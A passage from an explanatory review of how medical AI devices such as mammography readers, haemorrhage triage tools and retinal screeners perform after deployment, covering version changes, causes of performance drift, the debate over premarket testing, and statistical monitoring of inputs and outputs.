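In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme and reported that its performance differed between three machines. The data included only 130 cancers, so any differences in sensitivity are much less certain than differences in false alarms.

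AI can still work well in ordinary screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, and recalled about the same share of women (3.7% with AI and 3.8% without). The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may not be fully comparable. The averages could also hide changes at individual sites. Two radiologists still read the AI-supported examinations and could reject a false alarm before it reached the patient.

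### Triage tools for emergency scans

Triage software searches new scans for an emergency and alerts a radiologist when it finds one. Its accuracy in a hospital may differ from the figures in its FDA clearance because the maker chooses which scans to test it on. For example, Aidoc tested its BriefCase-Triage software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on 499 stored scans from six US sites, according to the FDA's clearance summary of July 2024. Sensitivity and specificity were both 94.4%, measured against the judgement of three radiologists.

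About 43% of those scans showed an embolism, and Aidoc excluded technically inadequate ones, such as those with motion blur or badly timed contrast dye. The summary gives a positive predictive value of 74.8%, which corresponds to a prevalence of about 15% rather than the test's 43%. Aidoc probably adjusted the figure to reflect ordinary practice.

Aidoc's software for detecting bleeding in the brain is a separate product, so the embolism figures are not a baseline for it. Savage and colleagues audited it at one centre, and *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports their results for 9,954 head scans. The software detected 87.8% of haemorrhages, and 79.2% of its alerts were correct.

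The software's true sensitivity may be lower than reported, because Savage and colleagues asked a neuroradiologist to decide only when the software and the radiologist's report disagreed. When the two agreed, the researchers accepted the answer as correct, so a haemorrhage that both had missed counted as a correct negative. The software made little difference to how quickly radiologists finished their reports, which took about two and a half hours on average with or without it.

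Other audits have found better accuracy. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) compared three haemorrhage detection services in routine use. The most sensitive service raised significantly more false alarms than the other two. The scans included image artefacts and the after-effects of surgery, which a clearance study might exclude, yet all three services performed within the range that earlier studies found in real clinical conditions (sensitivities of 92% to 98.1% and specificities of 89.7% to 96%). Savage's figure of 87.8% is below that range, but this could be due to differences in the products, patients or reference labels.

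In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested the haemorrhage detector RAPID ICH on consecutive emergency scans, which avoids the artificial mix of cases in a clearance study. But all the scans came from one scanner over three months, which is too short to reveal slow drift. They also excluded scans affected by movement, although confused or badly injured patients may be unable to lie still.

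### Images the device cannot read

A hospital has to care for patients even when the device cannot read their images. Unreadable images are an especially important problem in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A clinic photographs the back of the patient's eye, and the device either gives a result or rejects the photograph as too poor to grade. If a study counts only the graded photographs, its accuracy figures exclude the patients who received no result.

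Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have retinopathy. The device detects 90% of cases among the photographs it grades, but it rejects one photograph in five. If it rejects the same share of photographs from people with and without the disease, it grades 80 of the 100 cases and detects 72. Its reported sensitivity is 90%, but the clinic has found only 72% of the people with retinopathy.

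The clinic could refer everyone with a rejected photograph to an eye specialist. The specialist would then see 92 of the 100 people with retinopathy, but also 180 people without it whose photographs the device had rejected. In an area with few specialists, those referrals could delay treatment for everyone else. The results would be worse if people with retinopathy were more likely to have poor photographs, for example because they also had cataracts.

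Sebin and Karaman Sebin write that introducing AI can cause delays and workarounds, with uncertain benefit. Part of their evidence is a 2020 evaluation by Beede and colleagues of a retinal AI in clinics. Problems like these may appear only when clinics start to use the device.

Mammography AI also leaves some images unread. In Kelly's simulation, the AI replaced the second human reader except for about 7% of women, whose images it could not process. In Grampian, the researchers excluded 3.9% of screens on the maker's advice. Neither figure affects the reported sensitivity.

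The number of rejected images can also change over time, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera or trains new staff. A device that rejects more of the difficult images may appear to become more accurate, because the images it still grades are easier. Draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, a UK professional body, advises hospitals to track failure rates and processing times. A screening clinic could also usefully track the share of patients with rejected images who were later diagnosed by another route.

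### Which version was tested

An audit applies to one version of the software, and versions change often. In 2026, Li and colleagues published an analysis of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices over their whole time on the market. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, the analysis found that 44.9% of the devices had received software version updates. The analysis also linked adverse events and recalls to software defects, but the records only partly connect particular versions to later problems.

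The 44.9% does not show how many updates changed what the device detects, since some may only have corrected a display fault. But unless the maker explains what an update changed, a hospital can't know whether earlier test results still apply.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices has a separate entry for each authorization, so one product can appear several times. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) reduced the 1,614 entries to 1,195 distinct devices by removing version numbers and generic words from device names. The FDA's page for triage software lists 18 clearances for Aidoc alone, some for different conditions and some for newer versions.

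An audit of Aidoc's embolism software is hard to interpret unless it gives both the version and the threshold. Between an earlier clearance of BriefCase for embolism and the 2024 clearance, Aidoc retrained the model on more data, and the average time to an alert fell from 78 to 26 seconds. The new version also had five possible thresholds. At the most sensitive, it detected 99.5% of embolisms and wrongly flagged 13.3% of scans without one. At the most specific, it detected 86.0% and wrongly flagged 1.8%.

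Some versions may not have an entry on the list, because makers need a new clearance only for certain software changes and record the others in their own files. About a quarter of the entries are for scanners and other imaging systems, according to Alshahrani. One upgrade to such a machine could change both the image and the AI that analyses it, and a hospital could easily miss the change to the AI.

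A new version can also be better in one respect and worse in another. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026) evaluated a newer version of a haemorrhage detector, designed mainly to avoid missed cases. When this version found no bleeding, it was correct 99.2% of the time, but it had lower specificity and overall accuracy than the first version. A hospital that installed it without knowing this might attribute the extra false alarms to drift.

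Direct comparisons between versions seem to be uncommon. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) cites one earlier study of two successive versions of a mammography AI. In a comparison described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*, the updated software gave its highest score to a larger share of the cancers found by screening, but not of the cancers that appeared between screenings, which services most need help finding. The researchers concluded that the net benefit in clinical practice was unknown.

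*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* (Taib and colleagues, 2025) proposes that screening programmes regularly check mammography AI as its makers update it, as a practical alternative to repeated clinical trials. If a programme uses the same stored images for each check, any change in the results must come from the software. But stored images would not have revealed the problem in Grampian, where the AI stayed the same while the images it received changed. A programme therefore also needs to test the AI on recent images whenever it upgrades its mammography machines.

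### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

All these audits depend on people who also examined the images or later diagnosed the patients. Autonomous reporting removes the radiologist's check, because the AI labels an X-ray "normal" and issues the report itself. It appeals because it saves radiologists time. According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

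Oxipit has a European CE mark, which allows it to sell an AI product that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. UK hospitals cannot use AI this way because rules on medical radiation still require a person to sign each report. Studies of such systems report sensitivities above 99%, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. Even at 28% specificity, the AI would take more than a quarter of normal X-rays off radiologists' lists.

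Hospitals often check the quality of radiology through discrepancy audits, in which they look for disagreements between readings of the same image. They can't do this if only the AI has read an X-ray. A missed tumour might then be discovered only when the patient sought care again with worse symptoms, perhaps at another hospital. Nash and colleagues doubt that adverse event reports would reveal these errors, because people report so few problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has classified as normal.

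Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays and the AI reports 4,000 of them as normal. Radiologists read the other 6,000 as usual and find 3,000 with an abnormality. They also read a random 600 of the 4,000 and find three with an abnormality that the AI missed. The estimated number of misses among all 4,000 is 20 (3 × 4,000 / 600), so the AI's estimated sensitivity is 3,000 / 3,020, or 99.3%.

This estimate is uncertain because the sample contained only three misses. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses runs from about 4 to 58, so the sensitivity could be from 98.1% to 99.9%. If the radiologists had found no misses, the hospital could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the AI was wrong about fewer than 0.5% of the X-rays it called normal. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the radiologists would have to read about 3,000 of the 4,000, which would use up most of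 the time the AI had saved.

A sample of 600 X-rays would also include only about 30 from a group that makes up 5% of patients, which is too few to detect anything but a very high error rate. Nash and colleagues note that some studies found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities, so a hospital may have to sample some groups more heavily.

Ideally, the radiologists should not know which X-rays the AI has already called normal, since they might look at those less carefully. The hospital could mix the sample into their ordinary work. Nash and colleagues suggest a similar mix because radiologists who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what is normal.

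The hospital must also decide what "normal" means, because there is no standard definition. Labelling an X-ray with an old, harmless scar as normal could count as an AI error under one definition and not under another. A patient with a normal X-ray may also still need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. A radiologist who rechecks only the image would agree with the AI, so the audit should also include the doctor's reason for requesting the X-ray.

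## Finding the cause of a failure and whether earlier testing could have caught it

An audit can show that a model is performing poorly without showing why, and the right fix depends on the cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, says that applying the same correction to every failure is like treating a patient before making a diagnosis.

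In an example from outside medicine, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana (*Who experiences large model decay and why?*). Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, but in one subgroup the retrained model's AUC was only 0.42, below chance. When they updated the model only for the people and variables that accounted for the drop in performance, the AUC was 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup. The subgroup figures are very uncertain, but a model retrained for everyone may perform much worse for some people than its overall AUC suggests.

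### A procedure for finding the cause

An investigator should first check that performance has really fallen. With only a few dozen cases, the results can swing widely by chance, and a sepsis model's AUC can change greatly if the auditor changes the definition of sepsis or the scores that count. If the fall is real, the investigator can work through six questions:

| Question | Test | Result that points to this cause |
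|---|---|---|
| Did the model ever work at this site? | Re-score cases from the first months of use | Performance was already poor |
| Did the model, software or equipment change? | Run both versions on the same cases, and compare results before and after each equipment change | The versions disagree, or results jump on the date of a change |
| Did prevalence change? | Measure sensitivity and specificity on recent cases with reliable diagnoses | Both are steady, but positive predictive value has changed |
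| Did the inputs change? | Reweight the old cases to match the recent mix of patients | The reweighted old cases show the same fall |
| Did the relation of inputs to outcome change? | Check calibration in each subgroup | Predicted and observed risks have moved apart in particular groups |
| Do people use the model differently? | Track how often staff open, follow and override its alerts | The model is as accurate as before, but staff respond differently |

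The software check comes before the input check because a software fault changes the inputs, and an investigator who starts with the inputs may mistake the fault for a change in the patients. The prevalence check comes before the check of how inputs relate to outcome because a change in prevalence alone also changes the risk associated with a given set of inputs.

Banks can use a similar process of elimination when a credit score becomes worse at predicting who will default. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) checks whether the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether the inputs do, and attributes whatever remains to the model itself. This remainder also includes the effects of any untested causes, which is a weakness of the method.

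*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medical device regulator. It describes a procedure with three stages: confirming that performance has deteriorated, looking for changes in the patients or in the quality of measurement, and then reviewing how people assign the labels. The paper presents this procedure as a way to rank the likely causes, not to prove one of them.

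### Old cases, versions and equipment

To re-score old cases, the investigator runs the model on stored records or images from when the hospital began using it. The records must contain only what was known at the time, since a diagnosis added later could reveal the answer. If the hospital kept the original scores, re-scoring also tests for a software change, because a locked model should give an old case the same score as before.

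Re-scoring old images cannot reveal a change in equipment, because those images came from the old equipment, so the investigator needs the date of every upgrade. The speed of the change can also help identify the cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift, for example from an ageing population, might take 5 to 10 years, while a new guideline or diagnostic device can have an effect within days or weeks. The evidence that an upgrade is responsible is stronger when several machines are upgraded on different dates and each machine's results jump after its own upgrade, as in the Grampian breast-screening study.

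Rotalinti and colleagues classify the Grampian upgrade as covariate drift. This is statistically correct, since the distribution of pixel values changed, but the term could lead a hospital to look for a change in its patients instead of its machines.

### A fall in prevalence

Suppose a device has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients a month. The share of patients with the disease then falls from 10% to 2%:

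| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 180 | 116 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 16% |

Only about one alert in six is now correct, although the device separates ill patients from healthy ones as well as it did before.

A real loss of specificity could produce the same positive predictive value. If prevalence stayed at 10% and specificity fell to about 46%, the device would raise 90 correct alerts and 490 false ones, so about 16% would again be correct. But the total number of alerts would more than triple, whereas it drops by about a third after the fall in prevalence. A hospital can therefore get a first indication of the cause by counting alerts, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis.

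If the device also gives each patient a risk, an analyst can correct it for the new prevalence. With π₀ for the old prevalence and π₁ for the new one:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

In this example, the correction multiplies the odds by about 0.18, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 16%, and one of 80% becomes 42%. According to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), this kind of correction requires only an estimate of the new prevalence, so nobody has to label new images.

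The formula also provides a way to check whether only prevalence has changed. If so, the observed odds should be about 0.18 times the predicted odds in every group of patients. If the ratio is 0.18 in most groups but 0.05 in patients who had a lactate test, something else has changed for those patients, perhaps doctors' reasons for ordering the test.

All this assumes that the disease looks the same in the model's input data as it did before. That may be false if a clinic starts to screen people without symptoms, because cases among them are milder and harder to detect, as well as less common.

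The assumption is also less suitable for models that predict the future. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) attributes the difference to the direction of cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, so a change in prevalence disrupts calibration but not the AUC. In prognosis, patient characteristics such as age affect the later outcome. When the mix of patients changes, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUC can rise or fall, so a lower AUC may only mean that the patients have become more alike.

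van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models and found that the AUC did vary more for prognostic models. However, only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak. Sepsis predictors are harder still to classify because they combine causes of sepsis, such as old age, with its effects, such as low blood pressure. An investigator can't assume that either the AUC or the calibration will be steady.

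### Telling changed inputs from a changed relation

Suppose a model is at first wrong about 10% of patients under 75 and 20% of older ones. If 80% of the patients are under 75, the overall error rate is 12%. Two years later, half of the patients are 75 or older, and the error rate is 18%. To find out how much of the increase comes from the change in age mix, the analyst reweights the original cases to match the new mix. Each case from a patient under 75 gets a weight of 0.625 (50/80), and each case from an older patient gets a weight of 2.5 (50/20). The reweighted error rate is 15%, so the change in age mix accounts for 3 of the 6 percentage points.

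The change in age therefore accounts for three of the six additional percentage points. The other three come from a change in how often the model is wrong about patients of the same age. If the error rate is still 10% among younger patients, it must have risen to 26% among older ones, so the investigator should look for the cause there.

Singh and colleagues write the same calculation in a general form:

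E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the model's error, 0 and 1 stand for the old and new data, and Z₀ and Z₁ are the average errors in the old and new data among patients with the same inputs. The part in brackets is the effect of changed inputs, and the last part is the effect of a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

A model's accuracy can differ between groups mainly because the inputs differ or mainly because the same inputs relate differently to the outcome. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives an example of each. A model that predicted hospital readmission was 70% accurate among patients in general but only 53% accurate among those with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. An insurance model from Nebraska fell from 84% to 66% accuracy when applied in Louisiana, mainly because the same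 inputs, especially income, related differently to insurance coverage.

Reweighting works only if the old data include some patients like the new ones. No weighting of patients from 2019 can reproduce a ward full of people with COVID-19. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore separates the drop in performance on inputs that were rare or absent in the old data from the drop that occurs because difficult but familiar cases became more common.

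Statistical tests don't always reveal why a model's accuracy fell, even when they are calculated correctly. Singh and colleagues trained a readmission model at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, where its accuracy was 6.1% lower on average. In a subgroup with 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, changed inputs had lowered accuracy by 15.4%. Their tests identified the number of emergency department visits as the leading explanation for both the changed inputs and the changed relation between inputs and readmission. One variable rarely changes in both ways, so they suspected that its definition had changed. They found that the two hospitals extracted the number of visits from their records differently. After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. An analyst who relied only on the tests would have called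 this drift and perhaps retrained the model on faulty data.

A change in how cases are labelled can also look like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Rotalinti and colleagues mention new diagnostic thresholds and new editions of the international disease codes. To test for this, a hospital can ask clinicians to label a sample of old and new cases using a single definition. If the fall in performance disappears, the patients probably haven't changed.

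For images, it's less obvious what to compare. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a method that doesn't require diagnoses for the new images:

1. Compare the new images with old ones, using both the model's outputs and a general numerical description of each image from a separate neural network.
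2. If they differ, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the old images to match that prevalence, and compare again.
4. If the images no longer differ, attribute the change to prevalence. If they still do, the images themselves have changed, perhaps along with prevalence.

In mammograms from 250 examinations, the model's outputs alone revealed only 25% of simulated changes in the mix of scanners, while most of the separate image descriptions revealed at least 80%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against correcting for the wrong kind of shift. After the Grampian upgrade, for example, Mia's higher scores could have suggested that more women had cancer, and correcting for that supposed rise would have pushed the scores even higher. Because the method uses no new diagnoses, it cannot detect a change in the relation between image and disease.

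None of these tests is conclusive. In simulations with 8,000 records from each of two settings, Singh and colleagues' method detected a change in the relation within a subgroup only 56% of the time, so a hospital that finds nothing may still have a problem.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) tests a method for attributing a drop in a model's performance to its causes, using a drop that the researchers had partly caused. They removed older patients from the training data of a model that predicts death in intensive care, then tested the model in another region. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they corrected the age mix and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%, roughly in line with the estimate. But hospitals rarely know a cause in advance, and Rotalinti and colleagues regard dividing a loss among several causes as an unsolved problem.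 They give the example of sepsis, where a model's alerts can lead to earlier treatment, which simultaneously changes the patients' condition, the tests that doctors order and what those tests mean.

### Changes in how people use the model

A model can also be as accurate as ever while patients benefit less from it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors responded less and less to the computer's prompts over a series of procedures. This decline would show up in a log of prompts and responses, but not in the model's AUC.

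Clinicians can also trust AI advice too much. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect. A hospital can't determine from override rates alone whether its staff trust the advice too little or too much, since a low rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. It would also have to look at what staff do when the advice is wrong.

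### Which failures were knowable before sale

The table sorts the main failures described so far and two more from Sebin and Karaman Sebin: a health-risk algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for illness, and a risk model at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans.

| Failure | Cause | Could testing before sale have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mia would have recalled 47.7% of women at its preset threshold | Transfer failure | Yes, with images from that type of machine |
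| The Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy differed widely between hospitals | Transfer failure | Yes, with data from more hospitals |
| Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which probably inflated its results | Poor labels | Yes, with a better definition of sepsis |
| The health-risk algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were | Poor labels | Yes, with direct measures of illness |
| People having a heart attack got a "normal" result from a home rhythm monitor | Use | Yes, by observing ordinary users |
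| Devices flipped images or displayed the wrong reference ranges | Software or labelling fault | Probably, with ordinary software tests |
| Doctors responded less to repeated colonoscopy prompts | Use | Only in a study with many procedures per doctor |
| Emano Flow recorded sound at the wrong rate, and TruDi misplaced a curette's tip | Update failure | Not before the first sale, but before the update |
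| Mia's recalls jumped after the machines were upgraded | Update failure | Not for that particular upgrade |
| The Epic Sepsis Model's alerts surged when COVID-19 arrived | Drift (new disease) | No |
| The Veterans Health Administration's model raised more false alarms over time | Drift, exact cause unclear | Probably not |

The table includes only failures that somebody noticed and published, so it does not show how common each cause is. Many of the causes had little to do with the passage of time. Hospitals differed from one another, billing codes were unreliable, and people misread test results before the products went on sale.

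The machine upgrade is a borderline case. Mia's maker could not have tested the model on software that did not yet exist, but it could have predicted that hospitals would upgrade their machines. A maker can process the same raw images in several ways, measure how much the scores change, and warn hospitals if the change is large. Nobody could have prepared for COVID-19 this way, because no images or records of the disease existed.

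### How thin the evidence before sale is

Makers rarely publish enough to show whether they looked for the knowable failures. Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's public documents for 903 AI devices. For 505 of them (55.9%), the documents reported a clinical performance study. For 218 (24.1%), they stated that there had been none, and for the other 180, they didn't say. Even when there was a study, the documents often left out its design:

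| Design of the clinical study | Devices |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 259 |
| Retrospective | 193 |
| Prospective, not randomized | 41 |
| Randomized | 12 |

Only 145 of the 505 studies gave information by sex, and 117 by age group. A hospital with many elderly patients usually couldn't find out how well a device works for them.

Lin and colleagues found similar gaps in the summaries of the 691 devices they studied. The summaries gave no study design for 323 devices (46.7%) and no demographic details for 660 (95.5%). Six devices had data from a randomized trial, and three had results on patient outcomes. The summaries reported a safety assessment for 36.8% of devices cleared before 2021 but 13.4% of those cleared from 2021 onwards.

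Among the summaries that gave these numbers, the median study had 300 participants and the median number of sites was four. A study with 300 participants at four sites would average 75 per site. Even if half of them had the disease, a sensitivity of 90% measured at one site would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. A study of this size can show that a device works reasonably well on average, but it would detect only the largest differences between hospitals.

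Lin and colleagues acknowledge that makers may give the FDA evidence that the summaries omit. The figures therefore show what a hospital can learn before it buys a device, which may be less than the FDA knows.

### The dispute over stricter testing

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective evaluation before clearance or make clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, called for proper human studies before sale or "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025).

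The main objections are cost and delay. A trial that follows patients for a year would take far longer than the FDA's usual 90-day review, and the maker may have a newer version by the time the trial ends. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of planned changes to European law, adds that traditional randomized studies may be impractical for some AI devices, or a poor way to measure an algorithm's performance. The reform would make it easier to rely on non-clinical data such as computer simulations. The analysis favours this broader range of evidence but acknowledges that it may be too weak to protect patients, especially for higher-risk devices.

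Opponents can also argue that stricter testing does not prevent recalls. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Health Forum) examined 193 devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, between 2014 and 2023. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that 35.2% of them had had a serious recall by July 2025. Most features of the devices and their studies were not significantly associated with recalls. Mooghali and colleagues conclude that the results show "the limitations of premarket evaluation alone" and call for better monitoring after sale.

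This is good evidence that clinical studies before approval do not make a device safe from recall, but weaker evidence on whether AI devices need more of them. The study did not select devices for their use of AI, and 72% were implants. All of the devices had gone through the strictest route, so the study could not compare devices with and without clinical evidence, which is the comparison that matters for 510(k) products.

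Some of the results even favour stricter testing. Causes that arose before approval, such as faulty design, accounted for 71.7% of the recalls, and causes that arose afterwards for 10.6%. Many of the faults were therefore present when the FDA reviewed the devices, but the main studies typically followed patients for six to nine months, which may have been too short to reveal them. The most serious recalls, Class I, affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had a single group and no controls, but only 6.3% of those whose study had a concurrent control group. Only 20 devices in total had Class I recalls, so this difference could have other explanations, but it gives no reason to think that study quality is irrelevant.

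*PROACTIVE-AI* describes a model that predicts, when an AI device is cleared, whether it will later be recalled. The number of patients in clinical trials was the model's most influential feature. The paper presents this as support for Lee and colleagues' finding that devices without validation have more recalls, but the model uses Lee and colleagues' data, so it does not independently confirm the finding. Ren and colleagues found only a weak link between validation and recalls after adjusting for hardware and other features.

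Recall counts are also a poor way to settle the dispute, because many harmful failures never lead to a recall. Checking which known failures each remedy would have caught is more useful.

A prospective trial would be most likely to catch poor labels, misunderstandings by users and transfer failures. It would also show whether patients do better, which no test on stored images can do. But it would find transfer failures only at hospitals like those that take part. A trial of Mia in Grampian would have exposed the unsuitable threshold almost at once, while a trial limited to another type of machine might have missed it. Ordinary software tests can catch flipped images and wrong reference ranges more cheaply than a trial can. No trial before sale can catch a fault in a later update or the effects of a new disease.

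A clearance that expires could catch more of the failures, since the data for renewal would come from a period when the device was already in use. But a maker that retested the original version at the hospitals in its original study would miss both transfer failures and update failures, so the FDA would have to ask for results from new hospitals and for the version currently on sale. Patients would also be exposed to any fault until the renewal. A review every few years would have come too late to help with the surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19, which took only three weeks. If the clearance became permanent after one renewal, no later review would check for slow drift.

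Regulators may also struggle to enforce the deadline. The FDA has long given some drugs accelerated approval on preliminary evidence. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* notes that, for many of these drugs, the makers either did not complete the confirmatory trials or failed to show a benefit. The article still supports conditional clearance for radiology AI, arguing that regulators could be stricter because the devices can provide immediate feedback on their accuracy. Few makers seem ready to collect this feedback. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

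Two kinds of testing could address several of these failures and would be less expensive than a trial or an expiry date. A hospital can run a device silently on its own patients for a few weeks before relying on it, which would have exposed the problem with Mia's threshold. A maker can also test every update on cases with known answers. If Emano Flow's maker had measured a known flow of water with each new version of the app, it would probably have noticed the wrong recording rate before any patient used it.

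## Measuring performance in use and setting alarms

A silent trial before launch and a test of each update check a device only at those times, and its performance can decline in between. Ideally, a hospital would keep comparing the device's outputs with each patient's actual condition. But confirming that condition may take months or require a specialist's time, and for some patients nobody ever records it. Hospitals and manufacturers can therefore also monitor the model's inputs and outputs, which are available sooner.

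| Signal | What it requires | Time to show a large change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or the look of the scans | The data the model receives | Days to weeks | The change may be harmless |
| Outputs, such as the share of scans flagged | The model's results | Days to weeks | Missed cases hardly affect the total when the disease is rare |
| Performance against reference labels | Confirmed diagnoses | Often months | Cost, delay and patients without a label |

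### Testing for a change in the inputs

For a single number such as age, a hospital can compare this month's values with those from an earlier period. Images are harder to compare because each one contains so many pixels. One solution is to train a second model, a classifier, to tell old images from new ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. The test then uses m old images (x) and m new ones (y) that the classifier has not seen:

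t = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ)

Here f is the classifier's score, which is higher for images it classifies as old, so t is close to zero if the two sets are alike. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the analyst pools the images, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates t, repeating the process perhaps 999 times. If b of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000. With an alarm at p < 0.05, when nothing has changed, one test in twenty will still raise an alarm. A hospital that ran the test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

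Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared this test with two others on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They simulated shifts by drawing all the new images from one group, such as patients with other eye diseases. The classifier test did best overall. With 1,000 images from each period, half of them for training the classifier, it always detected a shift to lower-quality images or to patients with other eye diseases. It needed only 150 images from each period to detect a shift to photographs too poor to interpret, which were absent from the old data. A shift to women only was much harder to detect, since people can't see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. Even with 30,000 training images, the test detected that shift only 79% of the time.

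How easily a test detects a shift is a poor guide to how much harm the shift does. Koch and colleagues had also trained a model to find retinopathy serious enough for referral. Its sensitivity was 66% for both women and men, so failing to notice the shift in patients' sex would have done little harm. Its sensitivity was 82% for patients with other eye diseases and 58% for those without. The test would therefore have raised an alarm about a shift toward patients with other eye diseases, although the model missed a smaller share of cases among them, with slightly lower specificity. Koch and colleagues accept that a shift need not mean poor performance, and propose treating the alarm as a reason to investigate.

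*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. The average AUC of a model for identifying 14 findings hardly changed during the first wave of the pandemic. A test that combined a numerical description of each image with the model's outputs detected the change in the data, but only after a delay.

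Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. But a hospital mainly wants to know about harm, and the stable AUC is only weakly reassuring about that. The reference labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports and had no category for COVID-19, so the model could have ranked the 14 listed findings as well as before and still been useless for recognizing the new disease. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. In simulated shifts between hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings changed more but were also noisier.

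The same experiments showed that such tests can require many images. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it could not detect even large increases in the share of men. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a warning that late would be of limited use.

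By October 2026, researchers had a more direct way to separate detectable changes from harmful ones. A neural network first turns an image into a long list of numbers, and its last layer combines them into a score for each disease. Some changes to these numbers cancel out in the last layer. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, deliberately made such changes in two chest X-ray models, leaving every output the same to more than twelve decimal places. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs never did. The first monitor correctly detected a change, but that change could not have affected a patient.

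Badea and colleagues then altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The monitor of internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. The internal monitor's alarms were not a good guide to how much the models' probabilities had worsened. The average change in the predicted probabilities was a better guide, but it predicted the loss of AUC badly. One of the internal measures predicted that loss best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it is worried about before choosing a monitor. The alterations were artificial and both models were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, but Badea and colleagues got the same result from the deliberately harmless changes in two better models.

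### Watching the outputs

Counting alerts is the simplest form of output monitoring, and it works well when a device starts to flag far too many cases, as Mia did after the Scottish mammography machines were upgraded.

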